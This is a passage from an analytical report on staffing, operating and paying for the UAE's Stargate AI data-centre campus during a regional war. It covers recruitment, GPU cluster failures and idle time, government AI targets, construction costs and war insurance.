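The same small numbers also give reason to doubt that the shortage was severe. The UAE drew nearly 194,000 highly skilled workers in 2025, about 6% of all those who moved between countries, according to *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) by the consulting firm BCG. BCG counted 315,000 people with AI skills among the world's movers. If the UAE's share of them was also 6%, about 19,000 arrived that year. Even if the war had cut that number by a third, more than 12,000 would still have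 come, and a rich company with a famous project could try to recruit the few hundred it needed from among them.

BCG's definition counts anyone who lists a skill such as data science or computer vision, and most of them have never run a large cluster. BCG's data stop at the end of 2025, and the firm thought it was too early to tell whether the war would change the pattern.

### The AI university during the war

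The most specific evidence about AI researchers, one of the four groups, comes from Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). In April its president, Eric Xing, said that some students had left for a few weeks and then come back. Semafor's *Life returning to normal at Abu Dhabi AI university, president says* (2026) reports that nothing had hit the area around the campus, and that Xing thought people were anxious but daily work had changed little. Xing was speaking at a conference in Washington, where a university president would want to reassure future students and partners.

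The autumn intake is better evidence because these students actually came. More than 400 students from over 50 countries started at the university in August, about 260 of them postgraduates, according to 中华网's *阿布扎比人工智能大学开启新学年* (2026), a press text in Chinese. This was a few weeks after the truce collapsed. Since January, 24 researchers had also joined, bringing the faculty to 140, so about one in six may have been new.

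This counts against the broad claim that the war was keeping AI talent out. But some of the academics had probably signed contracts before February, since universities recruit many months ahead. Two new degree programmes added places, which could have kept the intake high even if interest in each programme had fallen. More than 40 of the new doctoral students already had a master's degree from MBZUAI, and Emiratis were the largest national group in the intake. The university did not say how many of the people it admitted did not enrol.

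Most students also pay nothing, because the Abu Dhabi government covers their costs. A 23-year-old without children may accept some risk for a funded doctorate, but a 40-year-old network engineer with a family and three other offers may not take the same risk for a job.

### How to test the claim

Better information exists, but the organisations that hold it have not released it.

| Information | Who has it | What would support the G42 executive |
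|---|---|---|
| Job offers made and refused, with reasons | G42, Khazna, recruiters | More refusals than in 2025, with safety as the reason |
| Time taken to fill technical posts | The same companies | Longer waits at the same or higher pay |
| New work visas by occupation | UAE immigration authorities | Fewer for engineers while applications from employers held steady |
| Visa rejections by occupation | The same authorities | No large rise, since rejections are a rival explanation |
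| Moves into the UAE by people with AI skills | LinkedIn, BCG | A sharper fall than in similar countries outside the war |

Refused job offers would be the most direct test of whether the war is deterring skilled workers. Candidates may cite the war when they want more money, so their stated reasons may be unreliable. If G42 advertised the same job in Abu Dhabi and in a country that Iran had not attacked, and refusals rose only in Abu Dhabi, the war would probably be the cause.

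The closest thing to useful published evidence is a report that LinkedIn prepared with the UAE's Ministry of Foreign Trade, in which they acknowledged volatility in hiring and talent migration in early 2026, according to Aletihad (2026). Dayanand, in *UAE jobs market shows renewed hiring momentum, LinkedIn report finds*, adds that inflows were improving by June. The published accounts give no monthly numbers, so inflows could still have been well below their 2025 level. The report ranks the UAE second in the world for attracting AI talent relative to population and presents this ranking alongside migration figures for 2025. Jassem (2026), in *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers*, also ranks the country second for net AI migration. Neither ranking covers the period after February.

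The evidence makes the executive's remark plausible for the spring, especially for Europeans and for people who could choose among several countries. It does not establish that G42 lost enough candidates to delay the campus. By the autumn, general hiring had recovered and MBZUAI had filled its classes, so repeating the claim in December would require new evidence. G42 has published no recruitment figures that would provide it.

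### Visas, tax relief and pay

The UAE had spent years trying to persuade skilled foreigners to settle. An ordinary work visa is tied to an employer, so a worker who loses the job soon has to find another or leave. A golden visa is usually valid for ten years and doesn't depend on an employer. The UAE grants it for merit and high salaries as well as for investment, and during the war holders stranded abroad could get help from Emirati consulates, according to Siddiqui.

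However, a golden visa offers little protection against losing an income. One of Siddiqui's interviewees, whose family was unemployed, lived on investments, and rising costs had led them to discuss emigrating. Siddiqui proposes a 12-month grace period for skilled workers whose visas expire, temporary unemployment support, and a new five-year visa for people who have lived in the Gulf for five to ten years. These measures would mainly help retain residents. Malit's *From Laissez-Faire to A Centralised State Approach* found that the UAE attracted skilled migrants from poorer countries more successfully than it kept them. Retention is therefore a weakness, but it is a different problem from the one the G42 executive described.

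The tax relief that officials began studying in March has the same limitation. Foreigners normally have to spend at least 183 days a year in the UAE to keep their tax status. The country has no personal income tax, so the status is useful mostly for showing other governments that they live in the UAE. Officials considered waiving the requirement, case by case, for residents who had left because of the war. In early May The New Arab still described the measures as under study.

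A waiver would encourage absent residents to keep their homes and jobs in the UAE, but it would also reduce the tax cost of staying away longer. That may be a good compromise for a consultant who works by video call, but a technician who maintains cooling pumps has to be on the campus. A waiver also would not help recruit engineers who have never lived in the UAE, because they have no tax status there to preserve.

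Higher pay is the obvious way to attract newcomers, and G42 can afford it. A bonus of $100,000 for each of 200 specialists would cost $20 million, less than 0.1% of the $30 billion cost Reuters reported for the Stargate cluster. Lea reported pressure on large companies to offer senior staff "risk premiums" and evacuation plans. MITSMR Middle East's *UAE Companies Expand Recruitment for AI Talent Despite Global Headwinds* notes that workers with AI skills already earned considerably more than others.

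Money has less effect on the best candidates, who can earn a great deal anywhere. The UAE's lack of income tax is also worth less to Americans, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and exempts only about the first $130,000 of foreign earnings. Parents may care most about whether their children are safe. An Egyptian engineer in Kuwait told AFP that his wife and daughter were going home while he stayed to work. G42 could similarly offer shifts of a few weeks with paid flights, as oil companies do for offshore crews, but it would then need more people to cover the same posts.

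### Remote work, local hiring and training

Remote work suits some of the four groups. A researcher on another continent can train a model in Abu Dhabi, and an engineer can diagnose most software faults remotely, but someone on site has to replace a failed cable or a leaking hose. Government customers who pay for systems under Emirati law may also object to administrators who log in from abroad. In Finance Middle East's *Bayt CFO*, the finance chief of the job site Bayt said that companies were reassessing remote work and incentives, and that most hiring was to replace people who had left.

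Many employers looked for candidates who were already in the UAE. Murphy told EnterpriseAM that if the war had redirected recruitment at all, it was towards people in the country, whether foreigners or citizens, and away from those "a thousand or ten thousand miles away". Hiring locally is quick and avoids having to persuade someone to move into a war zone. But if G42 hires a network engineer from a bank in Dubai, the bank then has a vacancy, and G42's hiring may leave other companies in the country short of the people they need to use AI.

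Training adds skilled workers slowly. Xing said that 80% of MBZUAI's graduates had stayed in the UAE. If the same share of the 260 postgraduates who started in August stay, the country will gain about 210 specialists, roughly 1% of the estimated 19,000 people with AI skills who moved there in 2025. Few of them will graduate before the full gigawatt is due in January 2028, because a doctorate takes about four years.

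The university is also training people who already have jobs. Employees of the satellite company Space42 and the state oil company Adnoc were among the first students in its applied AI programme, according to The National's *MBZUAI trains Emirati engineers to use AI in satellite technology* (2026). They are learning to use AI in their own industries, which will help create customers for the data centres but won't provide workers to run them. The applied master's is the university's only programme without full scholarships, as إبراهيم (2026) reported in November in *روضة المريخي*, so students or their employers have to pay the fees.

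The UAE still has very few top AI researchers of its own. In October MBZUAI chose Mohamed Almarei, who will study at Oxford, as the first holder of its Ruwwad fellowship for Emirati AI researchers (Christou, 2026, *MBZUAI fellowship puts Emiratis at forefront of AI research*). Training local technicians would reduce the campus's dependence on foreigners faster. An electrician or network installer with some experience can learn to work on liquid-cooled racks in months, in time for the halls due in 2027.

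## Putting the computers to work

A cluster may do little useful work for weeks, even with the racks installed and the staff in place. Bloch told Semafor that projects also lacked "the right knowledge and expertise to actually deploy". The most detailed public accounts of this expertise come from engineers in other countries, who have described what went wrong when they first trained large models on their machines.

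### From racks to a running cluster

| Step | Who usually does it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Install and test the racks | Technicians from the server maker and the data centre | GPUs drop out or slow down under load |
| Connect the network | Network engineers, with the switch maker | Jobs stop, or slow down as more GPUs join |
| Set up storage | Cluster engineers, with the storage company | Jobs take hours to start, and GPUs wait for data |
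| Schedule jobs | The cluster's operator | Long queues while GPUs sit idle |
| Serve models to users | The model's developer or a cloud company | Slow answers at busy times |
| Connect an organisation's data | The customer's IT staff, with a software supplier | Outdated answers, or staff seeing files they shouldn't |
| Build the application | Developers and the people who will use it | Trials that never reach daily use |
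| Keep it all running | Engineers on call and technicians on site | Repeated interruptions and lost work |

OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, so experienced companies will handle many of these steps there. A bank or ministry that wants its own system has to hire the expertise or buy it from a company such as Aleria. Bloch's remark about expertise probably applies more to these smaller customers than to the campus.

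A rack that switches on can still contain slow or faulty servers, so it needs further testing. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the South Korean GPU-management software company Lablup, describes problems on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, which belong to the same Blackwell family as the GB300. It reports that three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from training. At least two of the three had become slow without failing completely, which is harder to detect. One slow server delays all the others training the same model.

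New chips also fail in unfamiliar ways. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with recently released AI chips, found that alert systems designed for mature hardware often miss these failures. Stargate UAE is due to start with GB300s and may later add Rubins, so its engineers may twice have to learn how a new chip fails.

Network failures are frequent in a large cluster because it has so many parts. If each of 100,000 links fails on average once in five years, one will fail about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites a similar estimate and notes that a single failed part can stop an entire training job. The first phase of Stargate UAE needs about 100,000 GPUs, although they don't all have to work on one job. On a smaller Japanese cluster, network switches caused five of 21 infrastructure faults, according to *SAKURAONE* (2026).

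Some network faults slow the computers without stopping them. Engineers at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre ran into one while training Apertus, a public language model, on up to 4,096 GPUs. Performance got worse as they added GPUs, because a software setting left small control messages waiting behind bulk data. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centre traced the fault with its suppliers.

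### Why storage can leave GPUs idle

A training program works through its data in batches. While the GPUs process one batch, ordinary processors fetch the next from storage, as *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) explains. If fetching takes longer than computing, the GPUs have to wait.

Suppose fetching a batch takes 1 second and computing takes 0.7 seconds. Each batch then takes 1 second and the GPUs are idle for 30% of it, so the cluster does the work of a fully used one 70% its size.

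| Case | Fetching | Computing | Time per batch | GPUs waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 1.0 s | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 30% |
| GPUs twice as fast | 1.0 s | 0.35 s | 1.0 s | 65% |
| Fetching 43% faster | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 0% |

Faster GPUs would not help here because they would only spend more time waiting. With 100,000 GPUs, the original delay would waste the equivalent of 30,000. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) cites a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell GPU, so the idle capacity would have cost $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion.

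In a worse case at Uber, GPUs training recommendation models on tables with tens of billions of rows averaged only 12% use. Use rose to about 80% when engineers tested much larger models, which need more computing per batch, so the GPUs had been short of data. Copying the data to local disks did not help on its own, because ordinary processors still took too long to convert it to another format. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (Mittal, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing both the storage and conversion delays raised use above 60% and cut the time for a pass through the data from 22 hours to about 3.

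Small tests can miss such delays. The Korean cluster worked well with two to four servers, but with 60 it took more than eight hours to start training, when it should have taken minutes. Engineers from five organisations compared their records and found that the storage system was receiving many small, scattered requests, although the program was meant to read large blocks in order. They reorganised the files and adjusted the storage system, which cut the start-up time to less than eight minutes.

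A short test can also mislead because programs load some batches in advance. The GPUs run at full speed until they have used up this reserve. Then the time per training step suddenly rises, according to *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025).

Once the Korean training run was under way, its GPUs were busy more than 99% of the time, apart from short pauses to save progress. DDN advertises "sustained 99%+ GPU utilization" for its own products, but the Korean cluster used storage from a rival, VAST Data, so a buyer can reach that figure without DDN. The figure also depends on how the operator measures use. Sheinberg and colleagues showed that a common Nvidia tool can report 100% when only one of a GPU's 108 processing units is busy.

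GPUs that run many kinds of job are idle more often. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) monitored 756 GPUs at a university for a month in early 2026. During jobs of at least two hours, the GPUs were active 61% of the time. They had no program loaded for another 24%, sometimes because the job was still downloading a model. They had a program loaded but did almost nothing for the remaining 15%. About two-thirds of these idle spells followed heavy data traffic inside the server or over the network, which suggests many of the GPUs were waiting for data.

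These cases are stronger evidence for Bloch's claim about expertise than for buying more storage. Engineers at Uber and in Korea made most of their gains by changing software and file layouts. When the Korean cluster reloaded its saved progress after interruptions, its storage ran at only about a fifth of its maximum read speed. Better hardware did help in Switzerland, where training became much steadier after staff moved the data from hard disks to flash storage.

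### Sharing the GPUs and serving users

A cluster can have long queues and idle GPUs at the same time. Sheinberg and colleagues studied a Princeton University cluster of 319 GPUs over ten days in autumn 2024. Jobs that needed several GPUs waited a median of two days to start, yet the cluster used only 29% of its computing capacity. Every job reserved whole GPUs, even though half the jobs used less than 5% of their processing units. Users also had to say in advance how long a job would run, and about 80% were wrong by more than a factor of two, which made it hard for the scheduling software to fill gaps in the schedule.

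A company with one large project should waste less GPU capacity than a university, which has many inexperienced users. The UAE's shared clusters could still have a university's problem if many ministries and businesses reserved more GPUs than they used. Buying more chips would shorten the queues but leave most of the waste.

Serving models to users creates a different kind of idleness, because requests come in bursts and operators keep models loaded between requests so that users get quick answers. On the cluster that Lei and colleagues studied, GPUs serving live requests were idle for 61% of the time that they had a program loaded. When the researchers replayed public records of commercial traffic on their own machines, the idle share ranged from 14% to 76%.

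Serving AI models to customers matters to the campus because G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to export AI services, according to EconoTimes. Customers in several time zones would spread demand more evenly over the day. Operators can also use quiet hours for less urgent work, such as processing archives.

Outsiders would struggle to detect any of this. Satellite pictures can't show whether a GPU is computing, and electricity use is only a rough guide. In one job that Lei and colleagues measured, an idle GPU drew about 110 watts with a program loaded and 35 watts without one.

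### What the sellers say is already running

The last stages of deployment happen inside the customer's organisation. A company may keep its accounts in one system, its contracts in another and many of its decisions in email. Someone has to connect these systems, remove outdated copies and make sure the AI shows each employee only what they are allowed to see. Developers can then build a tool for a particular job and test it with the staff who do that job.

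DDN acknowledges that many companies get stuck at this stage, with "dozens or even hundreds" of trials that produce little value. It presents Aleria's software, running on DDN storage and Nvidia chips, as the solution. All the claims below come from the sellers.

| Use in the UAE | Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | Sensors with AI keep the grass in public areas green | Bloch |
| Construction | Companies can track delays and returns in near real time | Bloch |
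| Health care | AI is already part of healthcare systems | Bloch |
| Property development at Aldar | Work that took four to six months now takes days | Leandri and DDN |
| First Abu Dhabi Bank | The bank moved from 270 trials to daily use and saved about $110 million on cloud services | DDN, citing Aleria for the saving |

The irrigation example shows little about the ability to run large clusters, because a few ordinary servers could analyse moisture-sensor readings. Essaid also quoted Leandri on health care. Leandri was more cautious than Bloch, saying only that local systems "would" let hospitals process patients' data without sending it abroad.

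The claims about Aldar and the bank are more specific. In The National's *What the UAE's mega deal with Nvidia means for its AI sovereignty* (2026), Leandri similarly said that Aldar's time for designing residential projects had fallen from months to "two days or one week". AI could plausibly save that much time on drafting designs and reading tender documents, but it would not shorten a whole project as much, because surveys, approvals and construction would still take months. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs Aleria's parent company, has also chaired First Abu Dhabi Bank, so the bank may have had unusual reasons to choose Aleria, and its decision is weaker evidence of quality than a purchase by an unconnected bank would be.

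DDN also says that Aleria has delivered its platform to more than 1,000 customers. Leandri says the company started in January 2025, so it would have averaged at least ten new customers a week. That rate is hard to believe if each customer received a full installation with its own GPUs, though many may have bought only software. Essaid says about 60% of Aleria's customers are outside the UAE, which would leave around 400 of the 1,000 inside the country.

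Nvidia's Domenech said at the same event in May that the focus was moving from experiments to use ("The time is now"), but Essaid's report attributes no particular UAE project to him. Aleria made a stronger claim in March, when it announced its chip agreement with Nvidia. According to DC Post MEA's *Aleria to Deploy NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), the company had "already demonstrated" that countries could run such systems at national scale. If so, at least one company in Abu Dhabi already had much of the expertise that its partner Bloch called scarce.

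### The government's 2027 target and the adoption figures

The Abu Dhabi government wants to be the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. It plans to spend AED 13 billion ($3.5 billion) from 2025 to 2027, automate all its processes, move all its operations to a sovereign cloud and introduce more than 200 AI tools, according to the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*. Microsoft and Core42, a G42 subsidiary, are to provide the cloud. It can handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day, according to the UAE Government's *AI-enabled digital transformation via PPPP*.

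That load is small for the campus. Eleven million interactions a day is an average of 127 a second. Even if each needed a page of AI-written text, a few dozen of the 1,400 racks planned for the first phase would probably be enough. The government could therefore meet its target before the campus is finished. Connecting old records and redesigning services will probably take more effort than finding GPUs, so the government could still miss the target after the campus fully opens.

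The target is also easier to meet than it sounds, because automation does not always require AI: a simple program that renews parking permits automates a process too. The Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi reported that by the end of 2025, 95% of public employees had completed AI training and every government body had a chief digital and AI officer. However, completing a course does not show that employees can build or run these systems.

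Outside scrutiny would be useful because the people who check progress also have an interest in the suppliers. *Abu Dhabi reviews plans to become world's first AI-enabled government by 2027* (Alomar, 2025) reports that Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, chaired the October 2025 council meeting that reviewed the plan.

Supporters of the UAE's ambitions often cite its high use of AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 64% of working-age people there used generative AI in the second half of 2025, the highest share in the world. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share at 70.1% in the first quarter of 2026, which included the first month of the war.

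Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data from its own products and adjusts them for other devices and for internet access. Its *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that relying only on this data could bias the results. The UAE has many construction workers and domestic staff who rarely use a Windows computer. If they use AI less than office workers do and the adjustment doesn't fully allow for this, the true share is lower than Microsoft's estimate. Microsoft also invests in G42 and supplies the Abu Dhabi government.

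Even an exact figure for AI use would not measure the ability to run large clusters. Someone in Dubai can use a chatbot with only a phone, while engineers in another country run the computers behind it. The United States leads the world in AI infrastructure, but only 28.3% of its working-age population used AI at the end of 2025, which put it in 24th place. High use does help with the last stages of deployment, because employees who already use chatbots may adopt a new AI tool more readily.

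### Supplier teams, remote work and AI agents

Suppliers can provide some of the missing expertise. Nvidia and the server maker HPE helped solve the problems on the Swiss cluster, and Nvidia and VAST Data worked on the Korean one. A supplier's specialists see the same fault at many sites, so they may recognise it sooner than local staff. But they also serve customers in other countries, and some may be unable to travel to the UAE during the war.

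Suppliers are also offering help with applications. In November 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that OpenAI had signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and the public sector. The agreements should give customers there access to experienced developers but could also make Abu Dhabi more dependent on a foreign company.

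Engineers can do much of the remaining work remotely. The Korean cluster had 17 recorded failures in 55 days. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would have about 61 failures a day, or one every 23 minutes. Engineers usually respond first by restarting a program, resetting a GPU or rebooting a server, and they can do all three from another country.

Software can restart some failed training runs without an engineer. Lablup found that automatic restarts resumed training in four of 12 cases, while manual attempts succeeded one time in eight. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours without them. The sample is small, and automatic restarts kept failing when fewer than 60 healthy servers were available, because the job needed 60 at once.

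Remote work from abroad may not suit Aleria, which promised in 2025 that its systems would be "built, managed, and operated entirely within the UAE", according to Zawya's *Aleria and NVIDIA unveil UAE's next-gen sovereign AI and cloud ecosystem*. Taken literally, this rules out administrators working from other countries, so Aleria would need more local experts than a company that made no such promise.

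AI agents are the newest substitute for human labour. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents now do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This measures activity, so useful work may have increased less. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents were doing more troubleshooting and monitoring of research runs, but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

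OpenAI was reporting on its own product, used by its own expert staff. Still, finding out why a job has stalled is a large part of running a cluster, and agents already do similar work at OpenAI. Such agents could let a small team in Abu Dhabi run more machines, and OpenAI could use the agents at Stargate UAE. Aleria's customers might need to run agents on their own computers, because an agent that reads system records could expose confidential data to an outside company.

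Physical repairs would still need people on site. If one in ten of the estimated 61 daily failures had to be repaired by hand, technicians at the first phase would make about six repairs a day, in addition to maintaining the pumps, chillers and generators. An attack would require many more people at once.

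## Paying for the buildout during the war

Higher prices could slow the campus even if sites, power, chips and staff were all available, because the same budget would pay for fewer data halls. Bloch told Semafor in May 2026 that a large data centre that had cost $100 million to build five months earlier would probably now cost $200 million to $250 million. Semafor attributed the increase to worldwide competition for resources. Many analysts had instead expected prices to fall as more companies adopted AI.

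### Bloch's claim that costs had doubled

Most of the money for an AI data centre goes on computers. Epoch AI estimates their share of the capital cost at about 70%, and Bank of America estimates it at 80%, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The rest pays for the building, power equipment and cooling.

At the estimated 70% share, computers accounted for $70 million of Bloch's original $100 million. If no other prices changed, the computers would have to cost $170 million, about 2.4 times as much, for the total to double.

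GPUs are the largest part of the equipment bill. Sheinberg and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell GPU. At that price, the 100,000 chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. Epoch AI puts the whole phase at $7.6 billion, so GPUs could account for up to half of it. If GPU prices held steady, the increase Bloch described would require far higher prices for the other equipment in the racks.

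| What rises in price | Share of the original cost | Rise needed for $200 million | Rise needed for $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing equipment (Epoch AI's share) | 70% | 2.4 times | 3.1 times |
| All computing equipment (Bank of America's share) | 80% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Computing equipment other than GPUs | 20% | 6 times | 8.5 times |
| Building, power and cooling only | 30% | 4.3 times | 6 times |

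Memory and flash drives can become several times more expensive in a shortage, but network switches, cables and processors rarely do at the same time. For Bloch's figures to hold for a whole data centre, GPU prices would almost certainly have had to rise steeply too.

Other estimates from 2026 do not show such a jump. In May Soliman put the cost of a gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion, and Epoch's figure in November was $37.9 billion. If a gigawatt cost $38 billion in December 2025 and Bloch is right about the increase, it would have cost $76 billion to $95 billion by May. However, research estimates can lag behind suppliers' quotes. Epoch's estimates come to $38 a watt for both the first 200 MW and the full gigawatt, although the later halls will probably hold different chips. Epoch therefore seems to use a fixed rate, which would miss a recent rise.

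Bloch may have been generalising from his own market. Storage systems consist largely of flash drives, and a shortage of them could double DDN's quotes within months. If storage made up 5% of a data centre's cost, doubling its price would add only 5% to the total. Suppliers also benefit when customers expect prices to rise, because those customers order sooner. Bloch's claim is good evidence that some equipment had become much more expensive, but it is too imprecise to use in a budget. Quotes for the same machines from December and May would be much more useful.

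The war can explain only a small part of the increase. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that shipping disruption adds 10% to the cost of everything except computers in a short war, and 20% in a long one. That would add $3 million to $6 million to a $100 million build, while Bloch described an increase of $100 million to $150 million. Most of the increase must have had worldwide causes, which would also make a data centre in Texas more expensive.

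### Three prices for one gigawatt

Published prices for Stargate UAE range from less than $10 billion to almost $38 billion, mainly because they seem to cover different things.

| Price for 1 GW | Source | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 billion | Informa Connect | Buildings, power equipment and cooling |
| $30 billion | Reuters | The computers too, on a narrower definition than Epoch's |
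| $37.9 billion | Epoch AI | Everything, for 1 GW of IT power |

The lowest price is close to the normal construction cost. Middle East AI News' *UAE could invest billions of dollars in overseas data centres* cites an estimate by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend of $8.35 a watt for the UAE, or $8.35 billion for a gigawatt. Liquid-cooled AI halls probably cost somewhat more.

The $30 billion and $37.9 billion figures may differ because 1 GW can mean the power for the computers alone or for the whole site. Epoch assumes the computers alone draw 1 GW. If the whole site draws 1 GW, a PUE of 1.3 leaves about 770 MW for computers, which would cost $29 billion at Epoch's rate. Reuters' figure would also fit if it excluded the buildings, since the remaining 80% of $37.9 billion is $30.3 billion. Reuters' figure may also reflect 2025 prices.

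Abu Dhabi can afford any of these sums, even if G42 pays for the chips as well as the buildings. The investor Winston Ma wrote in a Semafor column that the main sovereign wealth funds of Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE together manage close to $6 trillion (Ma). $37.9 billion is 0.6% of that total, though the UAE's funds hold only part of it. In July Abu Dhabi's MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals, which it can spend anywhere, according to Fattah and colleagues.

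The full 5 GW would be a much greater burden, costing about $190 billion at Epoch's rate and $470 billion if Bloch's higher figure applied to all of it. Soliman acknowledges that the war has tightened Gulf governments' finances, and the UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Lack of money is unlikely to stop the first gigawatt, but the other four probably depend on foreign companies paying for part of the equipment or signing long contracts to use it.

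### Building in the UAE or the United States

American companies have less reason to sign such contracts if they can build at home for the same price. In *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, found that the total cost of building and running a hypothetical 100 MW data centre would be similar in the UAE and the United States.

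Construction was cheaper in the UAE, and permits caused fewer delays. The United States had cheaper energy, a better climate for cooling and an established data centre industry. GovAI concluded that American companies probably came for reasons other than low costs, such as subsidies, access to Gulf business or a hedge against delays at home. It called its estimates provisional because public data were sparse and nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 MW or more in the UAE. The model also left out how long large sites wait for a grid connection.

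Another comparison contradicts the surprising finding about energy. *Datacenters in the Desert* (2025), a paper on running language models in the Middle East, puts electricity at 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in the UAE and 10.9 cents in Texas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use 7.5 cents for an American data centre, slightly below the UAE price. Whether electricity is cheaper in the UAE therefore depends on which American price a company can get.

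The price of electricity makes little difference to the total in either case. At full load and a PUE of 1.3, the 100 MW centre uses 1.14 TWh a year. In the UAE, its owner would save $36 million a year compared with the Texas price in *Datacenters in the Desert*, or pay about $2 million more compared with the Carnegie price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such a centre to earn nearly $200 million a month.

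Water shortages can add about as much to the cost of building a data centre in West Asia as land does in the United States. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a study of data centre costs around the world, finds that water shortages add as much as $1.50 a watt in West Asia, partly because the power stations that serve a data centre need water too. Land adds as much as $1.63 a watt in the United States. For a 100 MW data centre, those maximums come to $150 million for water and $163 million for land.

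Phillips-Robins and colleagues account for time, which GovAI left out. They estimate the value of a 100 MW centre over 12 years in ten countries, counting income as well as costs. Before the war, the UAE came first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, largely because they expected a project there to start operating in about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States. They then tried two illustrative war scenarios.

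| Scenario | Delay | Added cost of everything except computers | War insurance per year | UAE compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% ahead |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital cost | 1.7% behind |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital cost | 7.8% behind |

The American centre is worth roughly $10 billion in this model, so the UAE goes from $350 million ahead to $170 million behind in a short war and $780 million behind in a long one. A six-month delay costs an American centre $353 million, and a year's delay costs $543 million. If delay costs about the same in the UAE, it accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in the short war and half of it in the long one.

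If the first phase of Stargate UAE opens in December 2026, it will have taken under 19 months from its announcement, which is faster than the peacetime estimate for the UAE despite the fighting. In the model, a three-month delay, such as the slip from the third quarter to the fourth, still costs $178 million for 100 MW, or about $350 million for the 200 MW of the first phase.

These results are less precise than they look. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, and they assume that computing sells for the same price everywhere. In their model, 5% more revenue raises a centre's value by about 8.5%, so a 2% discount for customers worried about Iranian missiles would be about enough to erase the UAE's 3.5% lead.

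The war makes natural gas more expensive for data centres elsewhere, as the trade publication Capacity points out. This may raise rivals' costs too, but it would hardly help the UAE. In the Carnegie model, doubling the gas price adds only $20 million to the costs of an American data centre with its own turbines.

### Protection and insurance

Fattah and colleagues report that perimeter walls, protection for servers and similar features could add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre. The estimate comes from Integrated Security Systems, which sells ballistic and blast-proof panels. The added cost for a gigawatt of capacity differs by billions of dollars depending on which costs the percentage applies to.

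| If 5–7% applies to | Base cost of 1 GW | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, at Turner & Townsend's rate | $8.35 billion | $0.4–0.6 billion |
| Everything except computers, at 30% of Epoch's estimate | $11.4 billion | $0.6–0.8 billion |
| The whole data centre | $37.9 billion | $1.9–2.7 billion |

One of the first two rows is more likely, because the price of a wall depends on the size of the building, not the price of the chips inside, and a security contractor would normally compare its bill with the construction budget. The estimate also seems to cover only simple measures. Underground halls and interceptors would cost more, and spare capacity would cost even more. With five sites, keeping a full gigawatt running after losing one would require an extra 250 MW, which would cost about $9.5 billion at Epoch's rate.

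Insurance can cover some of the remaining risk, but very little was available in the spring. Ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so developers have to go to a specialist market. Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, that $100 million of cover against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by early April. Meanwhile, the most a developer could buy for a single data centre had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million.

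The reduced coverage limit is the bigger problem. Before the war, an owner could have insured nearly 40% of the $7.6 billion first phase as a single property, but in April it could have insured only 1.3%. The premium on that 1.3% would have been $5 million a year, a small expense for G42. If insurers had been willing to cover the whole phase at the same rate, the premium would have been $380 million a year.

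Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a premium of 0.5% to 1% of capital cost, or $38 million to $76 million a year for the first phase. Full cover would have cost far more than that at April's prices, but the cover available was so limited that an owner could have bought all of it for far less. However, Peiser spoke six days before the first ceasefire, when insurance was probably close to its most expensive, and the market may have recovered since.

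In practice the owner bears almost all the risk. MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* reached the same conclusion about the region's oil and gas plants, where policy limits leave companies and governments to fund most of the rebuilding. It added that lenders are likely to pay more attention to war damage when they assess new projects. That may help explain why Pure Data Centre Group, a private developer, paused its investments while state-backed work in Abu Dhabi went on.

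### Would foreign companies still come?

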